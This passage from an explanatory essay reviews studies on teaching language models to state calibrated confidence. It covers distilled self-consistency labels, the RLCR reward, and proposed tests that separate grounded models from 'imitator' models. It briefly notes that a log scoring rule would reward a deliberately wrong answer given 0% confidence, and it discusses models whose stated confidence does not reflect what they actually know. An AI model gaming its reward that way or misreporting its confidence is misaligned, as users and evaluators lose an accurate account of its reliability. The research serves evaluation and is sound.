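But the labels taught GPT-3 to judge the type of problem. If GPT-3 got one of two similar problems right, both were labeled 50%, and training would penalize it for correctly stating 100% for one and 0% for the other. Lin and colleagues noticed this and stopped training early, after about 2,700 examples. They also note that an easy problem such as 10 × 10 could get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. A model that learned these labels perfectly would give every problem the average success rate for its type, as the subtle imitator described earlier does.

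### Teaching a small model how often it succeeds

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026) gave each question its own confidence label. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the label, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The paper describes this as teaching the model its own sampling consensus, but the labels also contain information from the answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has perfect consensus and still gets a label of 5%.

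The study preregistered a plan to train only on questions for which the model's most common answer was right. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low labels, so the model learned to write high numbers. On new trivia questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell by almost eight percentage points, which counted as a failure under the preregistered rules.

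Dropping the filter and training on all 2,000 questions raised the AUROC to 0.774. The model now stated either 5% or 95% confidence for nearly every question. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%, which implies a Brier score of about 0.21, a little better than stating 50% every time. Accuracy again fell by more than seven points. This version wasn't part of the study's plan and used one model and one training run, so the result needs to be replicated.

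The new number was informative, but training may have taught the model to recognize which trivia questions it usually fails, without checking how well it recalls each answer. The paper itself raises this possibility. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, the AUROC was only 0.616. A probe on the original model's activations reached 0.805 on trivia, so the information was there before training. But that information could also reflect how difficult the question is.

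A control model from the same study is more useful for the problem of matching numbers. The researcher trained it on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence labels at random, so that they carried no information about the questions. This makes the model an imitator by design. It learned its training data equally well, and its AUROC on new trivia questions was 0.501.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

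Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let the model find good numbers by trial and error. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. Their method, RLCR, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

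p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The reward is highest when q equals p, and among answers with accurate stated confidence, it is highest for the one most likely to be right. Some scoring rules lack the second property. Under the logarithmic rule, a model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0, than an honest guess with 50% confidence, which earns −0.19 on average.

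Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They kept both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. They left the irrelevant paragraphs in place. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Training | ECE, same kind of question | AUROC, same kind of question | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
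|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on the same kind of question was almost unchanged, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary training. RLCR also had the model analyze its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that analysis, the ECE on the same kind of question was still only 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

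This is a large improvement, but a model still gets the same reward for the same answer and number, whatever the number is based on. In the celiac example, model G would earn only 0.0225 more per patient than model I, so a model might not learn to use the blood tests. Removing paragraphs gives the model a better reason to check its evidence, since its success often depends on whether they are there. An evaluator could test whether the model checks its evidence by comparing its numbers for the same question with and without the paragraphs.

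RLCR's success also doesn't show that the model reads an internal signal. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen to predict correctness from the question and the ordinary model's written solution. On mathematics, this second copy reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR's stated confidence. On the paragraph questions, it scored 0.66, close behind RLCR's 0.69. RLCR's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar questions, where the second copy reached only 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that this advantage could come from shared internal representations, reasoning about uncertainty or the way reinforcement learning works, but their comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

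### Building models with a known source

Evaluators could test their methods on models whose source of confidence they already know. Training on shuffled labels is one way to build an imitator, but AUROC alone is enough to identify it. A more useful test would pair a grounded model with an imitator that states the same confidence on the test cases.

Researchers could take two copies of the same open model and write several thousand patient files about invented diseases, so that neither copy could have learned the answers beforehand. The most likely diagnosis would be right 65% of the time for files with only a history, 80% for files with a partial test and 95% for files with a full test. The researchers would train one copy to state the percentage for each type of file and the other to state 80% for every file. Both copies would then state 80% for files with a partial test, and an evaluator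 would use those files to test each method of telling grounded confidence from imitated confidence, without knowing which copy was which.

The results would give error rates, which most of these methods lack. Suppose a method flags as imitators 90% of the models built to imitate and 20% of the models built to be grounded. A flag would then multiply the odds of imitation by 4.5, raising a probability of 50% to 82%. The researchers could test TracVC the same way, because they would know which texts each copy learned its numbers from.

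Sindlinger and colleagues built pairs like this to check influence scores, though for grammar and facts rather than confidence. They trained one small model on a full set of texts and another on the same set without, for example, the sentences that show how "himself" and "herself" work. They confirmed that only the model trained on the full set had learned the rule, then checked whether influence scores picked out the removed sentences. On average the high-scoring texts were relevant, but they didn't always contain the rule or fact in question. One of the three methods they tested was gradient similarity, which TracVC also uses.

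The same design would work for confidence. Researchers could remove every text in which someone states a confidence level, retrain the model and see how its stated confidence changes. Repeating pretraining would take a lot of compute, but repeating the later stages would take much less because they use far less data.

Training labels don't completely determine what a model learns. The copy that trained on the three numbers might respond to the length of the file instead of the test results, so researchers would first have to edit new files to confirm that it had learned what they intended. The copy that always writes 80% is also cruder than an imitator that ordinary training might produce. A method could catch it and still miss a copy that had learned the average success rate for each disease. Evaluators would therefore need to build several imitators, including one that copies numbers from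 its prompt and one that bases its confidence only on how hard a question looks.
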